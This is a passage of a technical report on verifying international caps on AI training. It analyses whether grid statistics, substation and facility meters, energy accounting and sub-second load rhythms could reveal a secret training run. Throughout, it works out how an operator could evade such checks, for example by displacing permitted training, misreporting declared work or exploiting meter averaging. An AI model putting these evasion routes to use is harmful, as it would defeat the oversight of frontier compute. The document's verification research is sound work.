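Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of each and the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centered on zero. When everyone complies, the measured total will exceed the expected total by more than 1.645 standard errors only 5% of the time, so the verifier puts the alarm at that level. A secret run shifts the measured total upwards by the amount of electricity it uses. To set off the alarm 95% of the time, it has to lift the average reading a further 1.645 standard errors above the alarm level:

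minimum detectable diversion = (1.645 + 1.645) × standard error ≈ 3.3 × standard error

A 5% standard error on the IEA's 485 TWh is about 24 TWh, so the minimum detectable diversion is about 80 TWh, the energy of 89 runs of 10^27 FLOP. Using that much in a year would take about 9 GW of continuous power, enough for 7 million H100s. A verifier willing to miss half of all cases could detect diversions as small as 40 TWh, the energy of 44 such runs. One that wanted to cut both false alarms and missed diversions to 1% could detect only diversions of about 113 TWh or more.

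By the same formula, a verifier would need a standard error of about 0.27 TWh, or 0.06% of the world total, to catch a single run of 0.9 TWh. Berkeley Lab revised its 2023 figure by more than 70 times that percentage. To catch a run of 10^25 FLOP, the standard error would have to be about six parts in a million.

A standard error of 5% is probably too optimistic. If two independent estimates are equally uncertain, the typical difference between them is about 1.4 times the standard error of either. The 57 TWh gap between the US estimates for 2024 would then imply a standard error of about 40 TWh and a minimum detectable diversion of 133 TWh. The same calculation on the two world totals for 2025 gives a minimum of about 700 TWh, more than the IEA's estimate for all data centers. Two estimates are too few to give a reliable standard error, and some of the difference must come from definitions.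 But the estimates would have to be far more precise to detect a diversion of 0.27 TWh.

A verifier could instead look at total electricity generation, which power companies do meter. A secret run that added load would raise the measured total, but the verifier would need to know what the total would have been without it. That is hard because growth varies from year to year. In the Energy Institute's tables, the yearly change in US generation between 2016 and 2025 ranged from a fall of 2.9% to a rise of 3.7%, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points, or about 113 TWh at the 2025 level of generation. A verifier that expected average growth every year would have a minimum detectable diversion of about 370 TWh, which is more than the Energy Institute's figure for all US data centers. For China, the same method gives about 710 TWh.

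A verifier could reduce the unexplained variation with a demand model that corrects for weather and economic activity. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* links part of the US growth in 2024 to a hotter summer, and part of the growth in 2025 to a colder winter that raised the need for heating by about 10%. If these corrections cut the standard deviation by three-quarters, to about 28 TWh, the smallest detectable diversion would still be about 93 TWh.

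| Annual figure | Source of the error | Standard error (TWh) | Minimum detectable diversion (TWh) | Equivalent runs of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World data centers, 485 TWh | assumed 5% | 24 | 80 | 89 |
| US data centers, 2024 | gap between two estimates | 40 | 133 | about 150 |
| US generation, corrected for weather and the economy | a quarter of the past variation | 28 | 93 | about 100 |
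| US generation, uncorrected | past variation in growth | 113 | 370 | about 410 |
| Chinese generation, uncorrected | past variation in growth | 217 | 710 | about 790 |

### Averaging over time

Annual totals give a verifier one number a year. Grid operators record load at least every hour, so a verifier with their data could average thousands of readings over the life of a run. How much averaging helps depends on the kind of error.

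Random error differs from one reading to the next. A forecaster might expect too much air conditioning on Monday and too little on Tuesday, and over many days these mistakes tend to cancel out. Systematic error is the same every time, like a meter that always reads 1% high, and averaging leaves it untouched. If n readings have independent random errors, then:

standard error of the average = √(random error² ÷ n + systematic error²)

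As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second stays where it is.

The same thing happens when analysts add up servers. Smith and colleagues count 4.2 million servers with AI chips in the United States in 2024, and they apply the same assumptions to whole classes of servers. If a utilization figure is too high, it is too high for every server it covers, and counting more servers does not correct it. If the estimate for each server were instead wrong by 50% independently of the others, the errors would almost cancel, and the total would be off by only about 0.02%.

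### Regional grids

Texas is a useful example because one operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), runs most of the state's grid. Its load peaked at 85 GW in 2024, according to the Belfer Center. Grid operators forecast load a day ahead to schedule power stations, and a verifier could look for a secret run in the difference between forecast and actual load. If the random error is 2%, or 1,700 MW, a plausible round figure for a large grid, and the systematic error is 0.5%, or 425 MW, then the minimum detectable diversion from a single reading is about 5,800 MW. That is the power used by nearly 14 simultaneous runs of 10^27 FLOP.

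The verifier can average the errors over a 90-day run. Because hours within a day share the same weather, it is safer to count one independent error per day than 24. The random error then falls from 1,700 MW to about 180 MW. If that were the only error, the minimum detectable diversion would be about 590 MW, and the verifier would catch a 1,000 MW run. The systematic error raises the minimum to about 1,500 MW, and further averaging could not bring it below 1,400 MW.

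Half a percent may even be too small, because the lawful load is changing so fast. S&P Global (2026) expects data-center demand in Texas to rise by 35.9% in 2026, to 13.5 GW. That is an increase of about 3.6 GW, or roughly 880 MW every 90 days. To detect a 420 MW run amid this growth at the same error rates, the verifier would have to know the lawful growth to within about 130 MW, or 15%. The operator's own forecast wouldn't work as a baseline, because forecasters update their models with recent load and would soon come to expect a steady new load. The verifier would need a forecast made before the run began, corrected for every other change since.

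A run would be easier to detect where there are fewer data centers. S&P Global expects data-center demand in Indiana to more than double in 2026, to 1.6 GW. A 420 MW run would be about a quarter of that, compared with 3% of the figure for Texas. Tracking the combined load of data centers, without other customers, could also help. The Belfer Center counts more than 4,900 MW of data-center capacity in operation in Northern Virginia. If a verifier could predict the combined load of those data centers with an error of 2% of their capacity, the minimum detectable diversion would be about 320 MW, so the 420 MW run would be detectable. But another 1,000 MW was already under construction there, and the verifier would need to know how much of it had come into use.

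In July 2024, a voltage fluctuation in the same region caused 60 data centers to disconnect from the grid at once, and the sudden surplus of 1,500 MW forced operators to make emergency adjustments. The drop in load was about the same size as the smallest diversion that the verifier in the Texas example could find after 90 days of averaging. Operators noticed it easily because they could compare demand with a reading from a moment earlier, but a verifier looking for a load that has been running for weeks has to estimate what demand would have been without it.

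Grid operators' load figures also leave out on-site generation. The IEA expects that 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation may power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. The lower figure is about 36 times the power needed for a 10^27 FLOP training run lasting 90 days.

### Substations and feeders

A training run is harder to hide in electricity data collected closer to the customer, because there is less other load around it. Substations lower the voltage of power from high-voltage lines to supply a town, a district or one large customer, and lines called feeders carry the power on from there. Demand from a small group of customers is harder to predict in percentage terms, because one customer's change is less likely to cancel another's, but the prediction error in megawatts is far smaller.

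The next table compares these levels for secret runs of 10, 100 and 1,000 MW. Over 90 days on H100s, these runs would reach about 2.4×10^25, 2.4×10^26 and 2.4×10^27 FLOP. The assumed errors are illustrative. They are 2% random and 0.5% systematic for the regional grid, 4% and 2% for the substation, and 6% and 3% for the feeder. Other values would change the results in proportion.

| Level and normal load | Minimum detectable diversion, one reading | Minimum detectable diversion, 90-day average | 10 MW run | 100 MW run | 1,000 MW run |
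|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional grid, 85,000 MW | 5,800 MW | 1,500 MW | lost | lost | lost |
| Substation, 200 MW | 29 MW | 13 MW | lost | shows | too large for the substation |
| Feeder, 10 MW | 2.2 MW | 1 MW | shows | too large for the feeder | too large for the feeder |

A run that breached a cap of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days would draw 4.2 MW, so it would be detectable in feeder data but not in substation data. A run that breached a cap of 10^24 FLOP in the same time would draw 0.42 MW and be undetectable in both. Averaging over a longer period would barely help, since nearly all of the remaining error at these levels is systematic.

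The verifier would still have to decide how much load to expect at a substation that serves a data center. Smith and colleagues use an estimate that data centers draw on average only about half of the grid capacity reserved for them, so the size of the connection is a poor guide to normal use. The IEA adds that operators fill new buildings with servers gradually and often ask for a larger connection than they need at first. Load at a substation serving a new campus may therefore rise lawfully by tens of megawatts over several months. To tell that rise from a secret run, the verifier has to know how much power the building should be using.

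## Whether a diverted run changes a facility's total consumption

A meter on a single data center excludes every other customer, which removes most of the error in regional statistics. But it still measures the building's total power, so a verifier with no other data can detect only the difference between what the secret run draws and what the displaced work would have drawn.

### How much the total changes

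The difference depends on how hard the chips were working beforehand. Every chip has a rated power, which is the most its maker expects it to draw, and its load fraction is its average power as a share of that rating. The change in the site's demand is:

change = chips diverted × rated power per chip × (load fraction in training − load fraction before)

Suppose a declared facility draws 100 MW and its operator diverts 10,000 H100s. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server has a rating of 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip, so the diverted chips have a combined rating of 13 MW. In 90 days they would complete about 3×10^25 FLOP, three times the cap that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. If the chips run at 85% of their rating in training, the result depends on what they did before:

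| Displaced work | Load fraction before | Load fraction in training | Change in the site's demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (chips idle) | 25% | 85% | +7.8 MW |
| serving users | 60% | 85% | +3.25 MW |
| permitted training | 85% | 85% | 0 |

The secret run draws about 11 MW and uses about 24 GWh over the 90 days in every row. But when it replaces permitted training, the meter reading doesn't change, so no improvement in the meter would reveal it.

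### What chips draw when idle, serving and training

The conclusion depends on the load fractions in the table, which are round numbers and need checking against measurements. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) recorded the power of H100s at the US National Laboratory of the Rockies ten times a second. Each server holds four H100s and two CPUs, with a combined rating of 3,520 W. An idle H100 drew 72.5 W, and a whole idle server drew about 420 W, or 12% of that rating.

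That is half the 25% in the table, but an idle chip in a commercial service often holds a model in memory so that it can answer the next user quickly. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses readings taken every second for 31 days from 756 Nvidia chips in a university cluster. One of them, an L40S rated at 350 W, drew about 35 W with nothing loaded and about 110 W with a program loaded but doing almost nothing. In a separate test, a loaded chip was left inactive for up to 34 minutes, and its power stayed high throughout. Chips that served users spent 61% of their running time loaded but doing almost nothing.

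An idle floor of 25% is therefore fair for a site that keeps models ready. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the engineering literature, also puts it at 20% to 25%. If the diverted chips were empty and idled at 12%, the secret run would add 9.5 MW rather than 7.8 MW.

A chip's power draw varies a good deal while it serves users because the work has two stages. The chip first processes the user's whole prompt at once, drawing 80% to 90% of its rated power, and then generates the answer piece by piece, drawing 40% to 60%. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) gives these ranges and shows that the average depends on how many requests overlap. When Vercellino and colleagues served the language model Llama-3 70B on one server, power rose with the number of requests and levelled off near 2.8 kW, or 80% of the rating.

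Training usually draws more power than inference, though measurements differ on how much more. Vercellino and colleagues cite an earlier test in which an eight-chip H100 server peaked at 8.4 kW in training, 82% of its rating. They also cite a study of cloud data centers in which training clusters left about 3% of their available power unused at peak, compared with about 21% for inference clusters. When they trained an image generator on 16 servers with a combined rating of 56 kW, power varied between about 12 kW and 48 kW.

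| Work | Hardware | Power | Share of rating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing loaded | server with four H100s | 420 W | 12% | Vercellino and colleagues |
| model loaded, no activity | L40S chip | 110 W | 31% | Lei and colleagues |
| generating answers | A100 and H100 chips | varies | 40–60% | Wilkins and colleagues |
| processing prompts | A100 and H100 chips | varies | 80–90% | Wilkins and colleagues |
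| serving at full load | server with four H100s | 2.8 kW | 80% | Vercellino and colleagues |
| training, peak | server with eight H100s | 8.4 kW | 82% | cited by Vercellino and colleagues |
| a month of mixed university work | 756 chips of six types | 74,491 kWh | 42% | Lei and colleagues |

Training and serving can draw nearly the same amount of power. Vercellino and colleagues used their measurements to simulate whole sites. With every server busy, a site that trained and fine-tuned models drew at most 73% of its rated power, and a site that served users reached 80%. At those rates, moving 13 MW of chips from busy serving to training would lower the site's demand by about 0.9 MW. A large secret run would probably draw a larger share of rated power than their test jobs, which were standard benchmarks on at most 64 chips and spent part of their time waiting for data. But even at 85%, it would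 add only 0.65 MW if it replaced serving at 80% on the same 13 MW of chips.

The simulated data center in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* has a wider gap between serving and training power. Its serving load averages about 61% of the maximum, including constant overhead, and its training load works out to about 92%, so the same diversion would add about 4 MW. The researchers chose the serving level, so it isn't evidence of what real sites do, and their method doesn't rely on the difference. To use total consumption, a verifier would have to know how heavily the operator loads its serving chips, which varies more across the sources above than training power does.

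### Ordinary swings in demand

Data-center loads change all the time, mostly because user demand does, so an extra 3.25 MW is harder to find than it would be against a steady load. Wilkins and colleagues simulated a day at a site with 240 servers, using a record of real requests to a Microsoft coding service. The site averaged 0.63 MW and peaked at 0.75 MW in the afternoon. The standard deviation of its load was 12.7% of the average, and the largest change within 15 minutes was 0.11 MW, about 17% of the average. In year-long simulations by Vercellino and colleagues, the standard deviation at inference sites was 20% to 28% of the average. At a site averaging 100 MW, the standard deviations from the two studies would mean typical swings of 13 to 28 MW.

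The verifier's problem is easier than it looks from these numbers, because much of the swing is predictable. Load at the simulated inference sites rose after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m. and was lower at weekends. A verifier could learn this pattern, subtract it and average the remainder over several weeks.

Slow changes in demand are harder to remove. If more customers arrived and the average load fraction of all the serving chips at the 100 MW site rose from 60% to 62%, demand would rise by about 3.3 MW and stay there. Diverting chips from serving to training would add almost exactly the same amount. To catch that diversion at the 5% error rates used earlier, the verifier would need to predict the site's lawful load with a standard error of no more than 1 MW, or 1%. A standard error of 2.4% would be enough to catch the diversion of idle chips.

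Cooling demand also varies with the weather. Mughees and colleagues use a range of 1.1 to 1.2 for power usage effectiveness. If that figure rose from 1.1 in cool weather to 1.2 in a heat wave, a site drawing 100 MW would draw 109 MW with no change in computing. A verifier could correct for outdoor temperature, or meter only the cables that feed the computing equipment, which would exclude cooling.

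### A tenth of a gigawatt site

As sites get larger, the same percentage of their load can power a much larger run. Mughees and colleagues note that individual projects are approaching a gigawatt. If the operator of a 1 GW site gave a tenth of its power to a secret run for 90 days, the run would use 100 MW × 2,160 hours = 216 GWh. At the H100 speed used throughout, and with a fifth more electricity for cooling, 10^24 FLOP takes about 1.1 GWh, so 216 GWh is enough for roughly 2×10^26 FLOP. That is about 200 times the 10^24 FLOP cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, 20 times a cap of 10^25 and a fifth of a cap of 10^27.

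The estimate works out at 3.9 picojoules per operation for the whole site. As a rough check, one experiment in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* added work by running text through layers of a real language model, and each added operation took 2.5 to 3.2 picojoules. Those figures leave out the chip's baseline power, the rest of the server and the cooling, so 3.9 is plausible, although the experiments used an older chip, the A100.

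If the run displaced serving at 60%, the 1 GW site's demand would rise by about 29 MW, or 3%. If it displaced permitted training, the operator would complete one of the largest training runs considered in any of the proposals with no change in the site's total demand.

### Comparing energy with declared work

A verifier can learn more from energy accounting, the comparison of metered electricity with reported work that Wasil and colleagues suggest:

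unexplained energy = metered energy − energy the declared work should need − overhead

Overhead is the power that a facility draws whether or not its chips are computing, for example to run fans and keep idle chips on. If the operator of the 100 MW site truthfully leaves the displaced work out of its report, the verifier expects the 10,000 diverted chips to be idle and drawing 25% of full power. The meter shows them drawing 85%. The unexplained load is 7.8 MW, or about 17 GWh over 90 days, whatever the chips were doing before, including permitted training.

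However, an operator could bring the unexplained load back to zero by falsely reporting that the displaced training took place. Energy accounting therefore depends on a separate check that the declared work was done. The calculations in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* assume that such a check exists.

### Why the same work can need different amounts of energy

Even if an operator reports completely and honestly how many tokens (words or parts of words) its chips generated, that count is a poor guide to energy use without the number of requests handled at once. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded 405 runs in which Nvidia chips served users. The energy per token fell by a factor of 17 to 72 as the number of simultaneous requests rose from 1 to 256. The chip's power rose until it hit a limit, after which additional requests led to longer waits rather than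 more power.

A facility's energy use also depends on how the operator spreads requests among chips. Lei and colleagues replayed a record of requests on eight chips, first sharing them evenly and then concentrating them on fewer chips. Concentrating them cut total energy by 44% but made the slowest responses 80% to 93% slower. Average utilization hardly changed, so a verifier estimating energy from utilization alone would have expected about the same figure both times.

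With better information the estimates get much closer. Wilkins and colleagues trained a program on power measurements of particular models running on particular chips, then used it to predict the power of runs it had not seen. Its error in total energy was usually under 5%, but it was about 11% for two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. Their energy use depends on which parts are used, and the request record doesn't include that. DeepSeek-V3, a well-known model, is also a mixture-of-experts model. Some of the errors would cancel across thousands of servers, but the researchers warn that a systematic bias in the method would not.

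The 1 GW site uses 2,160 GWh in 90 days, and the secret run took a tenth of that. To detect the run reliably, a verifier would need a standard error of about 3%, which is better than the method of Wilkins and colleagues usually achieves on a single server. A cap of 10^27 FLOP is much easier to enforce, because breaking it within 90 days would take about half the site's electricity, and a standard error of 15% would be enough to detect that. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would require a standard error of no more than 0.15%. Energy accounting could plausibly enforce the highest cap at a site of this size if the operator's report is accurate, but no accuracy measured so far comes close to what the lower caps require.

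### How much computation total energy can rule out

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* works out the margin from the physics of the chip, and it is the most careful attempt so far. Its authors ask how much hidden work could fit inside the verifier's uncertainty about the declared work:

margin = declared operations × (highest − lowest plausible energy per operation) + uncertainty in overhead

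Dividing the margin by the energy per hidden operation gives the most hidden work that is consistent with the meter reading. Hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, so the smaller of these two limits applies.

An A100 running the same matrix multiplication in 60 different settings used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules per operation. Most of the variation came from the number format, which alone changed the figure by a factor of 13.5. If a verifier has confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range narrows to 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, and the remaining variation depends mainly on the values being multiplied. Overhead ranged from about 60 W to 101 W.

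Suppose the operator declares that an A100 ran at 42% of its 16-bit capacity, about 131 trillion operations per second. An honest run of that work could draw anywhere from 144 W to 287 W. This 143 W range plus the 41 W of uncertainty in overhead gives a margin of 184 W. The smallest energy per hidden operation that the verifier can safely assume is 0.51 picojoules, so 184 W could power 361 trillion hidden operations per second, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. The ratio can exceed 1 because the chip can do lower-precision arithmetic twice as fast.

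The 42% is the worst case for the verifier, because less declared work brings less uncertainty about that work, and more declared work leaves less spare time on the chip. The 1.16 is also a ceiling that no real schedule may be able to reach. But when the researchers tried to hide work on a second chip, they hid 0.41 of its capacity without raising total energy above what honest work could explain.

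The verifier can reduce the margin by learning more. The table shows how far the ceiling falls as each row adds a piece of information to those above it. The last column applies the same shares to a site with 100,000 H100s running for 90 days, but only as an illustration, because all the measurements come from A100s.

| What the verifier adds | Hidden work that energy cannot exclude, as a share of capacity | Same share of 100,000 H100s over 90 days |
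|---|---|---|
| confirmation of the declared number format | 1.16 | 8.9×10^26 operations |
| re-running the declared work under the same conditions | 0.34 | 2.6×10^26 |
| an assumption that hidden work resembles a language model | 0.071 | 5.5×10^25 |
| an assumption that the chip was never cold and empty | 0.059 | 4.5×10^25 |

Of the checks a verifier could carry out, re-running the work helps most, because it replaces a guessed energy per operation with a measured one. The A100s that the researchers tested differed from each other by only 2% to 3%. They assumed a somewhat larger gap between the verifier's chips and the operator's, 0.05 picojoules per operation. With a gap of 0.2 picojoules, the ceiling would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34. The verifier would also need to know the clock speed of the operator's chips, since a chip's voltage, and therefore its energy per operation, changes with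 clock speed. Without that information, the ceiling stays near 1. Nobody has deployed a way to read the clock from outside the chip, although the researchers suggest that an antenna beside the rack might work.

The remaining two steps are assumptions about the cheat. The assumption about language models is reasonable for a treaty on AI training, and it lowers the ceiling almost fivefold because real model layers use much more energy per operation than the least energy-intensive arithmetic. But that reduction is based on only two configurations of one small model. Even with every step applied, the figures in the last column stay well above a cap of 10^25 FLOP.

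Conditions at a real site would probably be worse. The researchers read the chip's own energy counter, but a meter outside the building would also record losses in the equipment between the grid and the chip. Mughees and colleagues put these at 2% to 3% in distribution within the campus, 2% to 4% in the backup power system, 4% to 6% in the rack's power supplies and 8% to 12% on the circuit board. Together, these losses leave 77% to 85% of the incoming electricity for the chip's circuits, before accounting for cooling. A verifier could narrow that range by measuring the equipment on site. The formula also has no version for thousands of chips at once, and the ceiling for a site depends on how the operator chooses to divide the declared work among its chips.

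### The comparison with plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium, which a state could use in weapons. The operator keeps accounts of the plutonium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks them. At the end of each period the operator measures what is left in the plant and calculates:

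material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

With perfect measurements and no theft, the amount of plutonium unaccounted for would be zero. In practice, some plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes or leaves with the waste, and every measurement has an error. A state that stole less than the typical error could expect the theft to be mistaken for measurement error.

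In 1990 Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated that about 246 kg of plutonium a year would have to go missing from a large reprocessing plant before inspectors could reliably tell. A plant that handles 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, at about 0.9% plutonium, separates 7,200 kg. If the accounting error is 1% of that, or 72 kg, the smallest loss that inspectors would catch 95% of the time, with 5% false alarms, is 3.3 × 72 = 238 kg. Fuel with slightly more plutonium gives 246 kg. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb, so inspectors relying on the accounts alone could miss enough for about 30.

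A 1% error in a data center's electricity accounts is larger in absolute terms at a larger site. At a 100 MW data center, inspectors using accounts with a 1% standard error could detect a 90-day training run of about 7×10^24 FLOP or more. At a 1 GW data center with the same percentage error, the smallest run they could detect would be about 7×10^25 FLOP. They could therefore enforce a cap of 10^25 FLOP at the smaller site but not at the larger one.

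Electricity is in some ways harder to account for than plutonium. Plutonium doesn't disappear when someone uses the plant for a different purpose, so removing any without a record leaves a shortage, and inspectors can measure the stock again. Electricity turns into heat whichever job the chip ran, leaving no stock to remeasure. A secret run that replaces permitted training creates neither a shortage nor an excess in the facility's electricity use.

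The errors also fall in different places. Inspectors at a reprocessing plant have to measure plutonium on both sides of the accounts, in forms that are hard to measure, such as hot acid solutions. At a data center, a good electricity meter is accurate to a fraction of a percent, so almost all the uncertainty is in the estimate of how much electricity the declared work should have used. Re-running some of the declared jobs might reduce that uncertainty, but a better meter wouldn't.

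Stolen plutonium has to get out of the building past cameras, seals and radiation detectors, which make up for much of what the material accounts miss. A trained model is a file that the operator can copy out over an ordinary network connection or keep using on the chips that produced it.

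## Whether the shape of a facility's load reveals training

A secret training run that replaces permitted work can leave a site's total electricity consumption almost unchanged. Readings taken several times a second could still reveal it, because power draw tends to rise and fall regularly with each training iteration.

### Where the rhythm comes from

Chips draw much less power while they wait for each other's results than while they calculate. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for AI racks, an H100's draw falls by about 80% within milliseconds when it stops to communicate. Other published figures for the average dip are nearer 30%. The depth differs from one run to another because engineers try to overlap communication with calculation, and only communication that doesn't overlap shows up as a dip.

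The rhythm shows up at the building's meter because the chips' power draw rises and falls in sync. If 10,000 chips each swing by 300 W in sync, the site's load swings by 3 MW. If they swing at independent times, most of the rises and falls cancel, and the load fluctuates by only about √10,000 × 300 W = 30 kW.

Inference servers also work in steps, generating one token for each request in a batch. But the software adds and removes requests at every step, so the steps vary in length, and the servers are not synchronized with one another. Prompts arrive at random, and processing them adds short bursts of load. The load may fluctuate a great deal, but not at any particular frequency.

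### A simulated data center

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* uses a simulated facility because it had no measured records from a whole one. The simulation is based on a model of training power that Ko and Zhu published in 2025 to study grid stability. Each simulated run completes between 0.5 and 1.5 iterations per second (0.5 to 1.5 Hz). The chips calculate for 55% to 80% of each iteration, and their power drops by about 30% for the rest.

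The researchers added only cadence drift to Ko and Zhu's model. Since one slow chip holds up all the others, an overheated chip or a congested network link can slow a whole run by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Daily temperature changes shift the speed by another 1% to 2%.

At the simulated site, one main job takes 90% of the peak computing power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs share the remaining 10%. The main job is a large training run in half of the test records and inference in the other half. The detector has to tell these two cases apart, which is harder than detecting any rhythm at all because the small runs leave faint rhythms in both.

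The researchers wrote their own inference model because Ko and Zhu had none, and they deliberately made it noisy. At the frequencies where training rhythms occur, the simulated inference load fluctuates more than the training load, but its fluctuations are spread across many frequencies.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

The method takes a five-minute record from a meter that takes 20 readings a second and cuts it into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the next by half. For each frame it calculates how much of the fluctuation occurs at each frequency from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz, in steps of 0.0625 Hz. This produces a spectrogram, a grid of 36 frames by 23 frequency bins, on which a training run appears as a bright line that drifts slowly up and down.

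The next step corrects for frames that are noisy overall:

contrast = ln(fluctuation in the bin ÷ median fluctuation across all bins in that frame)

A bin with ten times the median fluctuation has a contrast of 2.3, and a bin at the median has a contrast of 0. The method then looks for the path across the grid, one bin per frame, with the highest score:

score = (sum of the contrasts along the path − number of bins moved) ÷ number of frames

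Each move to a neighboring bin lowers the path's score by 1, so a move raises the score overall only if it gains more than 1 in contrast. The new bin must be at least 2.7 times as strong in one frame, or somewhat stronger over several frames. The penalty is there because a real cadence should drift slowly. Without it, the path could jump to the strongest bin in every frame, and pure noise would score well.

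There are about 10^49 possible paths, but Viterbi tracking always finds the one with the highest score without checking them all. It goes through the frames in order and, for each bin, keeps only the best path that ends there. It can drop the others because continuing one of them would never score higher than continuing the kept path in the same way. This takes about 19,000 comparisons. Engineers developed this kind of tracking for passive sonar, which listens for the sounds of ships, and physicists have used it to search for gravitational waves from spinning stars.

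Even a record that contains no training has a best path, so the verifier needs a threshold. The researchers scored simulated records from the site without its main training run and set the threshold at about 0.91, which only 1% of them exceeded. One inference record shown in the paper scored 0.73. At a real facility, a verifier would have to calibrate the threshold on records from a period known to be free of training, or on artificial records generated from the observed ones.

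### How many runs it caught

The researchers tested the tracker on 200 five-minute records with a large training run and 200 without, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. When the operator did not try to hide the run, the tracker detected every run if the drift in cadence had a standard deviation of 0.4 Hz or less, and 96% of runs at 1.5 Hz.

Simpler tests detect a sharp peak at one frequency, and drift spreads the peak out. The better of two such tests caught 98% of runs with no drift, 59% with 0.1 Hz of drift and 23% with 0.4 Hz.

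They also estimated how well the best possible test would do if it knew the average spectrum of both kinds of record, which no real verifier would. That test caught every run, and the tracker's detection rate was never more than 4 percentage points lower, so a more sophisticated method would gain little on runs that nobody has tried to hide.

The false-alarm rate is less certain than the detection rate. A rate of 1% across 200 compliant records means two false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate of about 0.3% to 3.6%.

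### The slowest meter that works

The researchers repeated the test with slower meters and with meters that average their readings:

| Meter | Runs detected |
|---|---|
| 2 to 20 readings a second, no averaging | close to 100% |
| 1 reading a second, no averaging | 33% |
| 1 reading every two seconds, no averaging | no better than chance |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 0.5 seconds | 94% |
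| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 1 second | 32% |

A meter that reads too infrequently records a false, slower rhythm. If a run has a cadence of 0.9 Hz and the meter takes one reading a second, each reading falls a tenth of a cycle earlier in the cycle than the one before. The readings then trace a 0.1 Hz wave, which is outside the range the tracker searches.

A meter needs more than two readings per cycle to record a rhythm correctly, so a 1.5 Hz rhythm should need more than three readings a second. Two a second was enough in the simulation because the false rhythm still fell within the searched range. A 1.3 Hz rhythm, for example, shows up at 0.7 Hz. Many meters, however, filter out changes too fast for them to record, which would remove the 1.3 Hz rhythm altogether. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second.

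Averaging causes a different problem. If the load rises and falls once a second, every one-second average contains one full rise and one full fall, so all the averages come out the same. The share of the swing that survives averaging is:

surviving share = |sin(π × f × τ) ÷ (π × f × τ)|

where f is the cadence in Hz and τ is the averaging time in seconds. At a cadence of 1 Hz, averaging over half a second leaves 64% of the swing, while averaging over a full second leaves none. At 1.5 Hz, averaging over half a second leaves 30%.

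The meter must therefore take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Electrical instruments can easily do this, but operators normally record data more slowly. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes power monitoring at a Meta data center. The power supply in each rack measures the load every tenth of a second, averages the measurements over one second and logs a value every few seconds. The hardware is fast enough, but the averaging removes most of the rhythm before the data is stored.

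### From five minutes to a day

A verifier would watch a site for weeks. A day contains 288 five-minute records, so a compliant site tested at a false-alarm rate of 1% per record would set off about three alarms a day. The researchers therefore combined the records into a single running test. For each record they calculated p, the share of compliant records that score at least as high, and converted it into a factor:

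factor = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

The test multiplies the factors together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A record with a p of 0.01, which only 1% of compliant records would match, has a factor of 5, so five in a row give 3,125 and set off the alarm. An ordinary record, with a p of 0.5, has a factor of 0.71 and lowers the product. The chance of a false alarm should stay below 1 in 1,000 however long the verifier watches. Three false alarms occurred in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, which is consistent with that limit.

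The guarantee assumes that errors are independent across records. At a real site, a machine with a regular cycle could run for weeks and raise the score of every record, so the verifier would need to calibrate the test on that site.

When operators tried to hide their runs, the test still detected 87% of the hardest cases within a day. Hiding took 93% to 267% more computing in small-scale tests on a model with 30 million parameters, so the increase for a frontier model is uncertain. If the increase were similar, a run of 10^24 FLOP would need at least 1.3 million H100-hours instead of 694,000, and a verifier who also checked the operator's log of chip time would have a larger discrepancy to find.

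### How small a run would show

A run that takes 90% of a site's computing power is very different from the diversions considered so far, some of which used 1%. The smallest run tested used a fifth, and the tracker detected every run of that size. But the rest of the load in that test consisted of smaller training and fine-tuning runs, and their rhythms may have contributed to the detections. The test therefore doesn't show whether the method would find a small run at a site that otherwise only serves users.

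A rough calculation suggests that the shape of a facility's load might reveal a training run that uses only 1% of its chips. Suppose an operator diverts 1,000 of a site's 100,000 H100s to training. The run draws 1.3 MW, so a 30% dip in its power changes the site's load by 0.39 MW. The other 99,000 chips fill about 12,400 eight-chip servers, each rated at 10.2 kW. If each server's power fluctuates by 40% of its rating, as in the simulated inference, and the servers fluctuate independently, their total fluctuates by about √12,400 × 4.1 kW = 0.45 MW. That is slightly more than the training swing, but it is spread across about 60 frequency bins, while most of the training swing falls in one or two.

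The line weakens quickly as runs get smaller because its strength depends on the square of the swing. A run on 320 chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, would produce a line about a tenth as strong, which would probably be undetectable in a five-minute record. A surge in demand affects many servers at a real site at once, so they are not fully independent, and the calculation therefore favors the verifier. Only measurements at a working site could confirm it.

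### Other loads with a rhythm

The tracker detects a regular rhythm, which some harmless loads also have. The researchers simulated five loads that don't train a model, including a scientific program with a training-like cycle, a power controller that switches back and forth, and inference requests that arrive in regular waves. Three classifiers that use more information than the tracker's score each flagged all five loads as training in at least 97% of records.

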